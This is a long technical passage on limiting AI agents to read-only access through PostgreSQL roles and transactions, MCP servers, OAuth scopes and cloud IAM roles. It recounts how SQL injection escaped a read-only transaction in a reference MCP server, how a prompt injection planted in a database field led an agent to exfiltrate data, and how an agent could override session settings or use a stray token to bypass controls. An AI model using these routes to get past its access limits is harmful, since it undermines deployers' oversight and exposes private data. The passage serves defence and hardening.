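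Even a single `SELECT` can do more than read. `SELECT ... INTO` saves its results in a new table, and `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` locks the rows it finds, so other users have to wait to change them. The filter also rejects some harmless queries, such as those that begin with `WITH` to define an intermediate result. Like Claude Code's command checker, the filter has to predict how another program will interpret the text.

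The SQL validator in AWS's own PostgreSQL server for MCP had a similar problem. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), crafted text could bypass the read-only check in versions before 1.1.7 and run operating-system commands on the machine hosting a self-managed database. In another bulletin about the server, AWS (2026) recommends connecting through a dedicated role with only the privileges it needs. The database then enforces those limits on any SQL it receives.

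### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of statements that PostgreSQL applies together or not at all. It ends with a commit, which keeps the changes, or a rollback, which discards them. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects statements that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables. It also rejects statements that create, alter or drop anything, or that change permissions.

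PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* states that a read-only transaction can still make some writes to disk. For example, a session can add rows to a temporary table that it created earlier, and PostgreSQL may write temporary files while sorting a large result. Neither affects the firm's invoices. However, a read-only transaction blocks commands that load data into ordinary tables but allows commands that export it, so an account with sufficient privileges can still write an export file to the server's disk.

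The larger weakness is that the session controls the transaction. In a 2016 PostgreSQL mailing-list discussion, *SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE affects SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY*, a developer explains that a session cannot make a read-only transaction writable after its first query. But the session can end that transaction and start a writable one. The restriction therefore stops accidental updates, but it stops hostile ones only if something else prevents the session from ending the transaction.

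### Read-only as a session default

An administrator can make new transactions read-only by turning on `default_transaction_read_only`, which is off by default. Postgres Weekly's *"Read-Only" Mode for PostgreSQL* suggests doing this for a whole server during a database move or upgrade, and notes that the change doesn't require a restart.

PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting can make transactions read-only by default, so developers don't have to request this each time, but any session can override it. For this reason, postgresqlco.nf's guide *default_transaction_read_only* calls it "not really a security setting" and recommends it mainly for preventing accidental changes. An agent that can send any SQL can turn the setting off before updating an invoice.

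### Roles that can only read

A role's permissions don't depend on the session's settings. PostgreSQL gives ordinary roles no access to other users' tables by default, so an administrator can create a role for the agent and grant it `SELECT` on the invoice tables. PostgreSQL checks the role's permissions on every statement and rejects a direct update, even if the session has ended its read-only transaction. A role like this would have stopped the "safe" SQL tool from committing changes to salaries, and Replit's agent from deleting production records.

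The agent's role must not own the tables or be a superuser, an account that bypasses permission checks. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, which reproduces PostgreSQL's documentation, every role can also create temporary tables and execute functions by default. Granting only `SELECT` therefore doesn't necessarily limit the role to reading.

### A SELECT that updates an invoice

Suppose the accounting database has a function called `open_invoice` that returns an invoice and records the time in the invoice's `last_viewed` field. If the agent runs `SELECT open_invoice(1042)`, the query looks read-only but updates the invoice.

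The result depends partly on whose permissions the function uses. By default, a PostgreSQL function runs with the permissions of whoever calls it. If its author marks it `SECURITY DEFINER`, an option in PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, it runs with its owner's permissions instead. This lets the firm allow staff to perform a specific action without giving them access to the underlying table. For example, a clerk could record that they viewed an invoice but not change its total.

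The same query has these results under the four restrictions, assuming that the first three use an account that can update invoices:

| Restriction | Function uses the caller's rights | Function uses its owner's rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `SELECT` filter | The update succeeds | The update succeeds |
| Read-only transaction | PostgreSQL rejects the update | PostgreSQL rejects the update |
| Read-only session default | Rejected, unless the session has overridden it | Rejected, unless the session has overridden it |
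| Role granted only `SELECT` | PostgreSQL rejects the update | The update succeeds if the owner can update invoices |

The filter misses a write inside the function because it checks only the start of the query. The read-only transaction blocks the write because its rules also apply to statements inside the function. The role blocks it only if the function runs with the caller's permissions. A `SECURITY DEFINER` function runs with its owner's permissions, which may be far broader than the agent's.

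A read-only role inside a read-only transaction protects against both versions of the function. But if the agent can end the transaction, it can still call the version that runs with the owner's rights. The administrator can prevent this by revoking the default permission to execute such functions and granting it only to the roles that need them.

CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes another risk of these functions, which run with their owner's permissions. An attacker who can create objects in a schema that such a function searches may be able to make it use their own table or function instead of the intended one. PostgreSQL's documentation advises function authors to exclude schemas that untrusted users can write to from the function's search path.

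### The flaw in the reference PostgreSQL server

Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server for MCP used a read-only transaction as its safeguard. For each query, it worked as follows:

1. It took a database connection from a pool, a set of open connections that several calls could share.
2. It began a read-only transaction.
3. It sent PostgreSQL the SQL text from the tool call.
4. It returned the result, rolled back the transaction and put the connection back in the pool.

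Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the text in the third step could bypass the restriction through SQL injection, in which input changes the commands a database runs in a way the developer did not intend. The server was supposed to run any query inside a transaction that the query could not interfere with. Because the server accepted several statements in one call, the text could end the transaction and then make changes that the rollback in the fourth step could not undo.

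A person with access to a chatbot could submit such text by asking the model to run it, and a prompt injection could have the same effect. In its demonstration, Datadog Security Labs deleted every table in a test database. The deletion required an account with write access, so connecting the server through a read-only role would have prevented it.

The researchers recommend a role that can read but not write in any case, but it would not have stopped a call from changing the settings of its database connection. The next call to use that connection would inherit those settings. In another demonstration, the researchers set a time limit of one millisecond, which made later queries fail if they took longer, even when they came from another user. By default, the setting lasted until the connection had been idle for ten seconds.

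The corrected server sends the text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one statement, so nothing can follow an attempt to end the transaction. It also closes the connection after each call so that changed settings don't affect the next call.

The flaw was present when Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and an independent researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog Security Labs reported it separately on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. On 9 April, Zed's developers released the fix in version 0.1.4 of their own copy of the server.

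Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May but archived the server the same day. It did not release the correction to npm or to Docker Hub, another service that distributes software. Archiving the project did not stop people from installing it. In August 2025, the flawed npm package, version 0.6.2, still had about 21,000 downloads a week, and the Docker image had about 1,000. These figures don't show how many people were at risk, because automated systems may download a package repeatedly and some installations may use a restricted role.

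Datadog Security Labs advises against using the archived server with any database that needs protection from writes. It recommends Zed's corrected version for those who cannot move to another server.

### Supabase's read-only option

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, lets developers make its MCP server read-only by adding `read_only=true` to the server's address. Supabase then runs every SQL query as a read-only PostgreSQL user. A query that ends its transaction still runs as that user, so it does not gain permission to update the tables.

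The option also disables tools that make changes outside the database, such as those that pause a project or deploy code. These tools use Supabase's management system instead of SQL, so a database role could not stop them. Supabase's server has to withhold them, so this part of the restriction depends on the server's code.

Read-only mode on Supabase's server is off unless the developer selects it. The sample address in Supabase's current documentation doesn't turn it on or limit the server to one project. A developer who copies that address unchanged gives the agent tools that can write to every project the connection can access. The server's README recommends read-only mode and says that addresses from the documentation include the relevant settings, but the current sample doesn't include them.

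The documentation used to show a safer configuration. In July 2025, Willison quoted a version with a sample configuration that was limited to one project and read-only by default. A user has since asked Supabase to add both options to its official connector for Claude, because the setup screen offered neither. According to the request, the connector had full write access to every project in the organisation. The request is undated, so developers should check what the connector currently offers before relying on it.

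Outside read-only mode, Supabase's server can ask the user to confirm SQL that it recognises as destructive. Supabase warns that this check may miss destructive operations. If the host cannot display the confirmation request, the SQL runs without it, although the host may have its own approval step.

Supabase handles notebooks (saved collections of queries and text) more strictly. If a notebook contains a statement that needs confirmation and the host application cannot prompt the user, the server does not run it. Plain reads run without a prompt as a read-only user, and so does a `SELECT` that calls a function that writes. In the accounting database, the read-only user's role would block `open_invoice` if the function ran with the caller's permissions, but the update could still succeed if the function ran with its owner's permissions.

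### What a read-only role still permits

A correctly configured read-only role can still read every row and column in the tables granted to it, unless a narrower rule applies. If the administrator grants access to every table, an agent that a bookkeeper asks to find unpaid invoices can also read payroll records and customers' bank details. The database doesn't check whether a query is relevant to the bookkeeper's request.

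This matters most after a prompt injection. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) discusses an attack that the security firm General Analysis demonstrated. The attacker planted instructions in a database field, and a developer's agent read the field and followed them. The agent collected private data and wrote it to another field that the attacker could see.

A read-only role would have blocked that last step. But as Willison points out, the agent could still have read the private data and sent it out through a different tool. Supabase calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode. It wraps query results in a warning not to follow any instructions in the results, but found that this reduced the risk without eliminating it.

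In that September 2025 article, Supabase advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data. Its documentation now allows a connection when a task requires production data, but recommends limiting the agent to one project, read-only mode and the narrowest query that can answer the question.

Reading can also slow or stop other work. Suppose the accounting database contains 200,000 invoices, and the model writes a query that mistakenly compares every invoice with every other one. PostgreSQL may have to check 40 billion pairs. The query changes no records, but it uses processor time, memory and disk capacity that the firm's staff need for their own work.

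According to PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults*, even an idle open transaction can prevent the database from removing old versions of rows. If an agent leaves one open for hours, tables that other users update may grow larger than necessary.

PostgreSQL can stop slow statements with `statement_timeout` and limit whole transactions with `transaction_timeout`, but both are off by default. An administrator can set these limits only for the agent's role. They work better against mistakes than attacks, because a session that can run arbitrary SQL can change its own timeout, as Datadog Security Labs demonstrated. The MCP server or a separate monitoring program can also cancel queries that run too long.

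### Limiting which data the agent can read

The simplest way to protect payroll records from an invoice agent is to give its role no access to the payroll table. PostgreSQL also lets administrators grant access to individual columns, so the firm could let the agent read the invoice number, date, total and payment status in the invoice table but not the customer's bank details.

A query that requests a forbidden column fails. `SELECT *` fails too because it requests every column, so a model that often uses it may need another attempt. The administrator should also check what functions return, since a function that runs with its owner's rights can disclose columns that the agent cannot read directly.

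Row-level security limits which rows a role can see. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, and PostgreSQL applies the policy to each query. For example, a firm that keeps books for several clients could use a policy to show an agent working for one client only that client's invoices. PostgreSQL also allows a separate condition for the rows a role may modify.

Here too, whether row-level security applies depends on the account the agent uses. According to PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass the policies, and table owners normally do too unless they opt in. This helps explain why row-level security doesn't make up for a poorly configured MCP server. Supabase says that MCP does not bypass its row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in the General Analysis demonstration ran with higher privileges.

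A session cannot reveal hidden rows by turning off the `row_security` setting, because PostgreSQL then returns an error when a policy would have applied. But if the policy chooses rows by a session variable, such as the current client's name, an agent that can run any SQL may be able to change that variable. Basing the policy on the role and giving each client a separate role is safer.

Hidden rows can also make an answer misleading. If the bookkeeper asks for the firm's total unpaid invoices and the agent can see only one client's rows, the query will return that client's total without an error. The tool should make clear which part of the data it covers. For work that requires complete results, the administrator can turn off `row_security` so that the query fails instead of returning a partial total.

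### Using a read replica

A read replica is a copy of a database that receives changes from the main server. If the replica runs on separate hardware, an agent's query that compares 40 billion pairs will slow the replica without directly taking processing power from the main database. The copy may be slightly out of date, so the agent might report an invoice as unpaid just after a customer has paid it.

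PostgreSQL's standard standby, a physical copy of the whole database, also rejects ordinary writes, and a session cannot turn this restriction off with a transaction setting. Even if `open_invoice` runs with its owner's rights, it cannot update `last_viewed` on the standby. A `SELECT`-only role would not prevent that update.

Not every replica has this protection. PostgreSQL also supports logical replication, which copies changes made in selected tables to another database that can accept writes of its own. A standby also does not stop a function from contacting an outside service, if the database allows that. An administrator needs to check what kind of replica the provider supplies and which functions the agent can call.

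A physical standby replica has the same tables and roles as the main server, so an account that can read payroll data on one can read it on the other. A firm can combine a replica, which limits the load on the main server, with a narrow role, which limits the records the agent can see.

### Databases without roles

Some databases, such as SQLite, have no user accounts and so cannot offer a read-only role. SQLite stores a database in an ordinary file, which the operating system can make read-only for the agent's process through file permissions or a sandbox. The deployer should apply the restriction outside the agent's control, because a read-only option in the tool's own code would still let other programs change the file.

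When a hosted edition gives every connection the same powerful account, the deployer can use a read replica if the provider offers one. The deployer can also export the necessary tables to a separate database, after removing columns such as bank details. If the agent changes or deletes the exported copy, the original records remain intact. The agent should not have the original database's password, and the deployer needs to refresh the copy often enough for the task.

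If the agent must query the original database, the MCP server can accept one prepared statement per call and run it in a read-only transaction on a fresh connection. The corrected reference server takes this approach, which doesn't need a separate role but only works if the database supports read-only transactions. The server still connects through a powerful account, so a bug in its code could expose that account's full permissions again.

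A server with fixed searches leaves less room for such a bug. `search_invoices` can accept only a payment status and a date range, rather than SQL, and insert them as values into a query its developer has already written. The bookkeeper can still find last month's unpaid invoices, but the model cannot use the tool to search the payroll table or delete an invoice. This design is less flexible, because the developer has to add another search when the bookkeeper asks a question that the existing ones cannot answer.

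## OAuth read scopes for mail, files and code

A firm that runs its own database can create a read-only role for an agent, but in Gmail, Microsoft 365 or GitHub, the provider decides which permissions exist. A user or administrator then grants some of them to an application through OAuth.

### From consent to token

Suppose the bookkeeper connects an agent to her Gmail account so that it can find invoices from suppliers. The connection works in four steps:

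1. The application sends her to Google's consent page and names the scopes it wants.
2. She signs in and agrees.
3. Google gives the application an access token, a string of characters that represents the scopes she granted.
4. The application sends the token with every request, and Google checks whether the scopes allow the operation.

Google enforces read scopes outside the application by rejecting any attempt to send mail with a token that can only read. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, scopes only limit what a token can do with the user's existing permissions, so they can't give an application more access than the user has.

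### Reading mail and files at Google

Gmail's read-only scope, `gmail.readonly`, covers every message in the mailbox as well as the account's settings. None of Google's documented Gmail scopes is limited to one sender, label or date range. An agent given this scope to read suppliers' invoices can therefore also read payslips and password-reset links. If the agent has another tool that can open a reset link and set a new password, read access to the mailbox could also give it write access to other accounts.

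Google sorts scopes into three classes, which determine how closely it reviews an application before release:

| Scope | What it allows | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gmail.readonly` | View all messages and settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.metadata` | View labels and headers, but not message bodies | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail on the user's behalf | Sensitive |
| `drive.readonly` | See and download every file | Restricted |
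| `drive.file` | See, edit, create and delete only the files the user uses with the application | Non-sensitive |

Google's restricted scopes get the closest review, but three of those in the table can't change anything, and the two scopes that can write are in classes with lighter review. The classes mostly reflect how much data a scope exposes. They would be a poor guide for approval prompts, because a host that asked only about restricted scopes would require approval for a search but let the agent send mail without it.

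An application that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it must also pass a security assessment. An agent that sends messages to a model in the cloud would probably need one. The assessment may show that the developer handles mail carefully, but the token still gives access to the whole mailbox.

The narrower metadata scope would let the agent read headers, which include the sender and subject line. It could then list which suppliers wrote last month, but not read the amount due in the body of a message. Subject lines can also reveal private information, which may be why Google restricts this scope as well.

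A small write can require a much broader scope. Under `gmail.readonly`, Google would reject any attempt by the `get_message` tool described earlier to mark a message as read. Adding a separate `mark_as_seen` tool requires `gmail.modify`, which also permits composing and sending mail. The host could still withhold other write tools, but Google would no longer stop the application from sending mail.

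Google Drive's `drive.readonly` scope lets an agent read all of a user's files but change none of them, so it can download a bookkeeper's payroll file but can't damage her invoice spreadsheet. The `drive.file` scope limits the agent to files she uses with the application, but lets it edit or delete them, including the invoice spreadsheet if she picks it. Google's reviewers favour `drive.file`, and Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive scopes if their features only involve specific files. An application that only reads files can therefore end up with permission to edit them, though it can see far fewer.

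### One mailbox or every mailbox

Applications access mail in Microsoft 365 through Microsoft Graph, an interface to the company's online services. In Graph, the name `Mail.Read` covers two types of permission to read mail, delegated and application. Microsoft explains that a delegated permission lets an application make calls on behalf of a user, while an application permission lets it act under its own identity with no user signed in.

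An agent with delegated `Mail.Read` can read the mail of the user who signed in and granted it. If an administrator grants `Mail.Read` to the application itself, the agent may be able to read everyone's mail. The security company Netskope, which requests the application permission for its own product, describes it as "Read mail in all mailboxes".

Developers may choose the application type when no user is present to sign in, as with an agent that collects suppliers' invoices overnight. The agent may need only the firm's accounts mailbox, but without a further restriction it can also open the director's.

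Administrators can narrow the grant in two ways. They can choose `Mail.ReadBasic`, which covers only basic properties of messages, although Merill's guide to Graph permissions shows that its application type also extends to all mailboxes. They can also set an application access policy, which limits an application to chosen mailboxes. PoliteMail, an email software maker, recommends such a policy to its customers because its product never needs access to every mailbox. The policy is a separate setting, so an administrator who approves the permission without setting the policy gives the agent access to the whole firm's mail.

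### Private code on GitHub

GitHub's older, "classic" tokens have no read-only scope for private code. The `repo` scope grants both read and write access, along with control over collaborators, invitations and webhooks, which notify other systems of changes. Some other classic scopes separate reading from writing, such as `read:org`, which allows an application to read an organisation's membership but not change it. The `notifications` scope lets an application read a user's notifications and make one small change, marking them as read.

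GitHub introduced fine-grained personal access tokens in October 2022. The tokens had over 50 permissions at launch, and users could set each one to no access, read, or read and write. GitHub (2022) gave the example of a token that can read issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks, but not the code they concern.

A programmer who wants an agent to find a bug in the firm's invoice software can create a fine-grained GitHub token with `contents` set to `read` and limit it to the software's repository. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, every token can also read all public repositories. An organisation can require an administrator to approve a fine-grained token before it can access the organisation's private resources.

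Unlike classic tokens, fine-grained tokens still don't work for outside collaborators on an organisation's repositories, for several organisations at once, or for GitHub's package service. A contractor who helps with the invoice software as an outside collaborator therefore has to use a classic token, which gives the agent write access even though the contractor only needs the agent to read.

A user who signs in through a browser may still have to grant `repo` to let a host read private code. They must if the host's maker registered it with GitHub as an OAuth app, which uses the broad scopes, rather than as a GitHub App, which uses fine-grained permissions.

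### Three layers in GitHub's MCP server

Three controls affect whether an agent can write through GitHub's MCP server. GitHub's own service checks the token's permissions, the server applies its read-only mode, and a host may use the labels on the server's tools to decide when to ask the user.

The server handles tokens differently depending on their type. In January, GitHub (2026) described three cases:

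| Type of token | What the server does |
| --- | --- |
| Classic | Hides tools whose scopes the token lacks |
| Fine-grained | Shows all tools and leaves GitHub's service to refuse calls |
| OAuth sign-in to the remote server | Asks for further scopes when a call needs them |

Hiding tools based on a token's scopes can't separate reads from writes for private code. The June documentation for GitHub's MCP server lists `repo` as the required scope for both `get_file_contents` and `delete_file` (GitHub, 2026). A classic token that lets an agent read a private repository therefore also makes `delete_file` available.

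Read-only mode removes the writing tools instead. It takes priority over other settings, so the server leaves out `delete_file` even if the programmer has requested it by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes calling `create_repository` on a server running in this mode. The server replied that the tool did not exist, so a host can't get around the mode by calling a tool missing from the list.

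The source code quoted in the same article confirms that the mode relies on each tool's `readOnlyHint` and treats unlabeled tools as write tools. The mode and the label are not independent safeguards, because one wrong label could both keep a deletion tool on the list and remove the host's prompt.

The table shows what would happen if an agent tried to delete a file from the private repository. "Narrow" means a fine-grained token that can only read the code, and "broad" means a classic token with `repo`.

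| Token | Read-only mode | Label on `delete_file` | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | On | Correct | The tool is not available |
| Broad | On | Correct | The tool is not available |
| Narrow | Off | Correct | GitHub refuses the deletion |
| Narrow | On | Wrongly read-only | The tool is available, but GitHub refuses the deletion |
| Broad | Off | Correct | The deletion succeeds if the host runs the call |
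| Broad | On | Wrongly read-only | The deletion succeeds, possibly without a prompt |

If any one of the three fails, the agent still can't delete the file through this server. In the last row, one mistake by GitHub's developers is enough if the user already has a broad token, as is normal with classic tokens and private code. Classmethod's article therefore recommends combining the mode with a fine-grained token.

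A broad token is also dangerous outside the server. Users who run the server locally often keep the token in a configuration file or an environment variable. If the agent has a shell and can read the token, it can use it to call GitHub directly, bypassing the server's read-only mode. A narrow token limits what the agent can do through either route.

When GitHub combines tools, it keeps reads separate from writes, which makes the tools easier to label accurately. For example, `pull_request_read` has nine methods for viewing proposed code changes, while a different tool creates, submits and deletes reviews. The read-only label on `pull_request_read` stays accurate as long as nobody adds a method that writes.

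The Model Context Protocol post reports that about 17% of users use read-only mode, but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. Some of the other 83% may be protected by tokens that can only read, and many connect the server because they want the agent to open issues or propose code. Read-only mode is off by default, although GitHub recommends it "for safe exploration".

None of these controls affects what the agent reads. Anyone can write an issue in a public repository, so the server has a separate lockdown mode that checks whether an item's author has permission to change the repository's code. If not, the server returns an error instead of the issue. It also filters out comments from authors without that permission. This reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it also hides bug reports written by the public, which the programmer may want the agent to read.

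### Write access requested in advance

A service can enforce a read scope only if the application requests one. Many connectors, which link an agent to an outside service, can both read and write. Their developers may find it easier to request all permissions at sign-up than to ask for more later.

Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* documents a server that searches mail and creates drafts. The server requires `Mail.ReadWrite`, so a user who only wants to search must also let it change their mailbox. It also requests `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared`, which covers mailboxes that colleagues share with the user, though it uses this permission only when an optional feature is on. Both permissions are delegated, so the server can't access mailboxes the user can't open.

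The calendar service Cronofy asks every user for the `drive.file` scope so that it can attach files to events. Cronofy says in *Why do you need access to my Google Drive?* that it tried to make the request optional, but that the available methods needed more than one application and more powerful scopes.

A platform can also override a user's choice of scopes. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the workflow platform n8n reported that they had configured a Google project with only read scopes but could sign in only by granting full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`, and suggested creating a custom credential. n8n may have changed the built-in credential since.

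Scope requests can also grow over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they add features but never give any up when they drop features. It presents this pattern as common but does not measure it.

The consent screen is the user's main chance to notice what access an application is requesting. GitHub shows the requested scopes, and users can grant fewer, then or later. But the screen lists only what the token will permit and doesn't show which tool needs each scope or when the agent will use it. The bookkeeper can see that a mail connector requests permission to change her mailbox, but not that it needs this only for drafts, which she never intends to write. If she refuses a scope, the connector may fail altogether, as the n8n user found.

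No published study appears to have counted how many agent connectors request write scopes they don't need, but two have examined related problems. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) studied how MCP applications use APIs and found that the applications often run with excessive privileges. It also notes that they serve so many purposes that it is hard to decide in advance what each one should be allowed to do. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) looked for flaws in how servers implement OAuth.

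Researchers could start without logging in to anything. MCP requires servers that support its authorization rules to publish metadata, and many list their scopes there. Comparing those lists with the servers' tools would reveal some servers that request write access but only read data.

### Asking for more access when a task needs it

An application can instead begin with read access and request more when the user asks for a change. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how this works for MCP servers reached over HTTP. At the accounting firm, with scope names invented for the example, it might go as follows:

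1. The host contacts the accounting server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it needs, `invoices:read`.
2. The bookkeeper consents, and the host receives a token with that scope.
3. She searches for unpaid invoices, and the call succeeds.
4. She asks the agent to void a duplicate. The server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `invoices:write`.
5. The host requests a new token with both scopes, and she sees a second consent screen.
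6. If she agrees, the host repeats the call with the new token.

She can judge the second request better because it comes just after she has asked for a change. If she had only asked for a search, a request for write access would be a warning that the model had chosen the wrong tool or followed planted instructions.

If the server specifies no scope in the first step, the host requests every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but if the server's developer lists every scope, hosts will request write access at the first sign-in.

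The host requests both scopes in the fifth step so that it doesn't lose the first. WunderGraph, which makes API management software, described a client that got stuck in an infinite loop because it didn't combine scopes. Such a client can lose one permission when it gains another, then have to request the lost one again. The July 2026 rules make the client responsible for combining scopes.

When scopes are combined, access builds up. After the bookkeeper voids one invoice, the agent keeps its write access for later calls, even when she only wants a search. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database using a permission the user granted three hours earlier. MCP's procedure for extra scopes checks whether the token permits the call, but not whether the user is still present or wants this deletion, so the host still needs an approval prompt.

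A read scope on an MCP token also protects less than one on a Gmail token if a separate company runs the MCP server. MCP forbids servers to pass on tokens meant for other services, so the bookkeeper's token never reaches the accounting system. If the server's code doesn't check for `invoices:write`, only the limits on the server's own credential can stop an unauthorized change. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* cites earlier research that found servers commonly reuse a stored authorization without checking who is calling. A clerk with read access could then make changes under the bookkeeper's wider grant.

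Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output don't follow this procedure. Under MCP, they should take credentials from their environment, so the user chooses the permissions when creating the token and sees no later request for more.

Even a well-timed request can include only scopes that the service has defined. `invoices:write` would let the agent void any invoice, even though the bookkeeper wanted to void only one. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396 in 2023, lets an application send a structured description of the access it wants, including the actions and the particular data. The bookkeeper could then approve voiding invoice 1042, and a service that supported the extension could refuse to void any other. MCP's July 2026 authorization rules don't include the extension among the standards they build on, so a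 host can't assume that an MCP server supports it.

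## Read-only roles in cloud platforms and Kubernetes

Cloud customers control access to their servers, storage and databases through roles or policies, which list the operations an account may carry out. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply ready-made read-only versions that an administrator can attach to an agent's account. The provider enforces these roles and decides what "read-only" covers across its many services. The ready-made roles differ widely in how much data they expose.

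### Listing resources and reading their contents

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm keeps scanned invoices in a bucket, which is a container for files in S3, AWS's storage service. An agent that lists the bucket gets the files' names, sizes and dates, while one that reads the files gets the invoices. Both operations count as read-only because neither changes anything, but reading the files exposes far more.

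AWS has three policies that an administrator might consider for an agent that should only look. The broadest is ReadOnlyAccess, a long list of permitted actions in which an asterisk stands for any ending. In the version of 18 May 2026, AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* lets an account do the following, among much else:

- read rows from a Keyspaces database (`cassandra:Select`)
- fetch the results of SQL queries run in Athena (`athena:Get*`)
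- read the settings that applications load from AppConfig (`appconfig:GetConfiguration`)
- read CloudFormation templates, the files that describe a firm's servers and services (`cloudformation:Get*`)
- read what AI agents have saved in Bedrock AgentCore's memory (`bedrock-agentcore:GetMemoryRecord`)

The policy also allows reading files in S3 and log entries. It doesn't allow retrieving passwords from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for credentials, but this protects only the passwords that developers keep there. An agent with ReadOnlyAccess can, for example, read a database password that someone has typed into a CloudFormation template.

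AWS recommends ViewOnlyAccess instead of ReadOnlyAccess for accounts that should list and describe resources "without data read permissions". In the forum thread *CloudQuery compatibility with ViewOnlyAccess instead of ReadOnlyAccess*, a user wanted to run CloudQuery, which inventories a firm's cloud resources, without letting it read data. The reply was that ViewOnlyAccess gives only a very limited view. For example, it allows listing accounts and roles in AWS's permission service but not fetching their details.

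The SecurityAudit policy is for software that checks whether an AWS account is set up safely. VMware, whose product requires the policy, describes it as access to read security configuration metadata. An auditing agent could check whether the invoice bucket is public without opening an invoice. The agent may still come across passwords that developers have left in configuration. An administrator can attach a second policy that denies the riskiest actions, because in AWS a denial always overrides a permission.

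Campus Explorer took this approach years before AI agents used such roles. According to Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)* (2015), the company wanted its read-only roles to show which resources were active and how they fitted together, but not the sensitive data inside them. Amazon and Campus Explorer meant different things by "read-only", and the post does not describe Amazon's policy as a mistake.

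Microsoft Azure separates listing from reading more sharply by distinguishing management operations, which concern a resource as a whole, from data operations, which concern its contents. The built-in Reader role allows every management operation classed as a read and no data operations. An agent with this role can find the firm's storage account and its settings but can't open the files, which requires a separate role such as Storage Blob Data Reader. The agent can often read log entries, though, because Azure treats many log queries as management reads.

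Google Cloud's Viewer role is closer to AWS's ReadOnlyAccess. It predates Google's narrower roles and covers most services in a project. By default, the project's viewers can also read the files in a new storage bucket, though an administrator can remove that access.

| Role | Files in storage | Log entries | Configuration | Values in the provider's secret store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS ReadOnlyAccess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
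| AWS ViewOnlyAccess | Names only | No | Basic details | No |
| AWS SecurityAudit | No | No | Security settings | No |
| Azure Reader | No | Yes | Most settings | No |
| Google Cloud Viewer | Yes, by default | Most | Yes | No |

### The same request under two AWS policies

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent for the total of September's invoices, which are in a bucket called `firm-invoices`. The result depends on the policy attached to the agent's account:

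1. The agent asks S3 what the bucket contains. Both policies allow this, and S3 returns 40 file names.
2. The agent requests the first file. S3 treats this as a different action, `s3:GetObject`. ReadOnlyAccess allows it and S3 sends the invoice. ViewOnlyAccess does not, and AWS returns an error that names the account, the action and the file.
3. With ReadOnlyAccess, the agent opens the other 39 files and adds up the amounts. With ViewOnlyAccess, it can report only that there are 40 invoices and when someone uploaded them.

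ViewOnlyAccess therefore protects the contents of the invoices but prevents the agent from completing this task. It also leaves file names visible, and a name such as `final-demand-smith-ltd.pdf` reveals a customer's debt. ReadOnlyAccess lets the agent finish, but if the firm has encrypted the files with its own key, the account also needs permission to use that key.

Neither policy suits this request well, because the agent needs to read only one bucket and ReadOnlyAccess lets it read all of them. AWS's policy for S3 alone also grants `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*` permissions on every resource, so the agent could download files from a payroll bucket. Because customers can't edit AWS's ready-made policies, the administrator has to write one that covers only `firm-invoices` and attach that instead.

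### How a provider decides what counts as a read

AWS assigns each of its thousands of actions one of five access levels: List, Read, Write, Tagging or Permissions management. List actions show that a resource exists. Read actions return its contents or its attributes, so downloading an invoice from a bucket and looking up the bucket's region are both labelled Read. Software that permits every Read action therefore allows both.

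An operation's name is a weaker guide to what it does than its access level. ViewOnlyAccess includes some `Get` actions for Resource Explorer, a search tool. AWS explains that these behave like `List` actions, although each returns a single value. The ReadOnlyAccess entry for API Gateway, `apigateway:GET`, is named after the HTTP method, so it depends on the same convention as the rules that ChatGPT and Copilot use to guess risk.

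An operation that returns data can also disturb the system it reads from. In 2015, Campus Explorer objected that AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy let an account pull messages off a queue, where programs leave work for one another. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Missing Features* (2015) says the company denied that action in its own read-only roles. AWS labels receiving a message from SQS, its queue service, as a Read operation, even though SQS then hides the message from other programs for a while. If an agent picks up a payment notice, the program meant to process the payment has to wait, and if this happens several times, SQS may set the message aside as undeliverable.

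The name of each Azure operation ends in `read`, `write`, `delete` or `action`, and the Reader role allows everything that ends in `read`. What Reader permits therefore depends on how Microsoft classifies each operation. For example, fetching a storage account's keys only returns information, but anyone with the keys can change or delete the files. Microsoft classed that operation as an `action`, so Reader excludes it. If Microsoft had classed it as a `read`, anyone with the role could have obtained write access to the storage.

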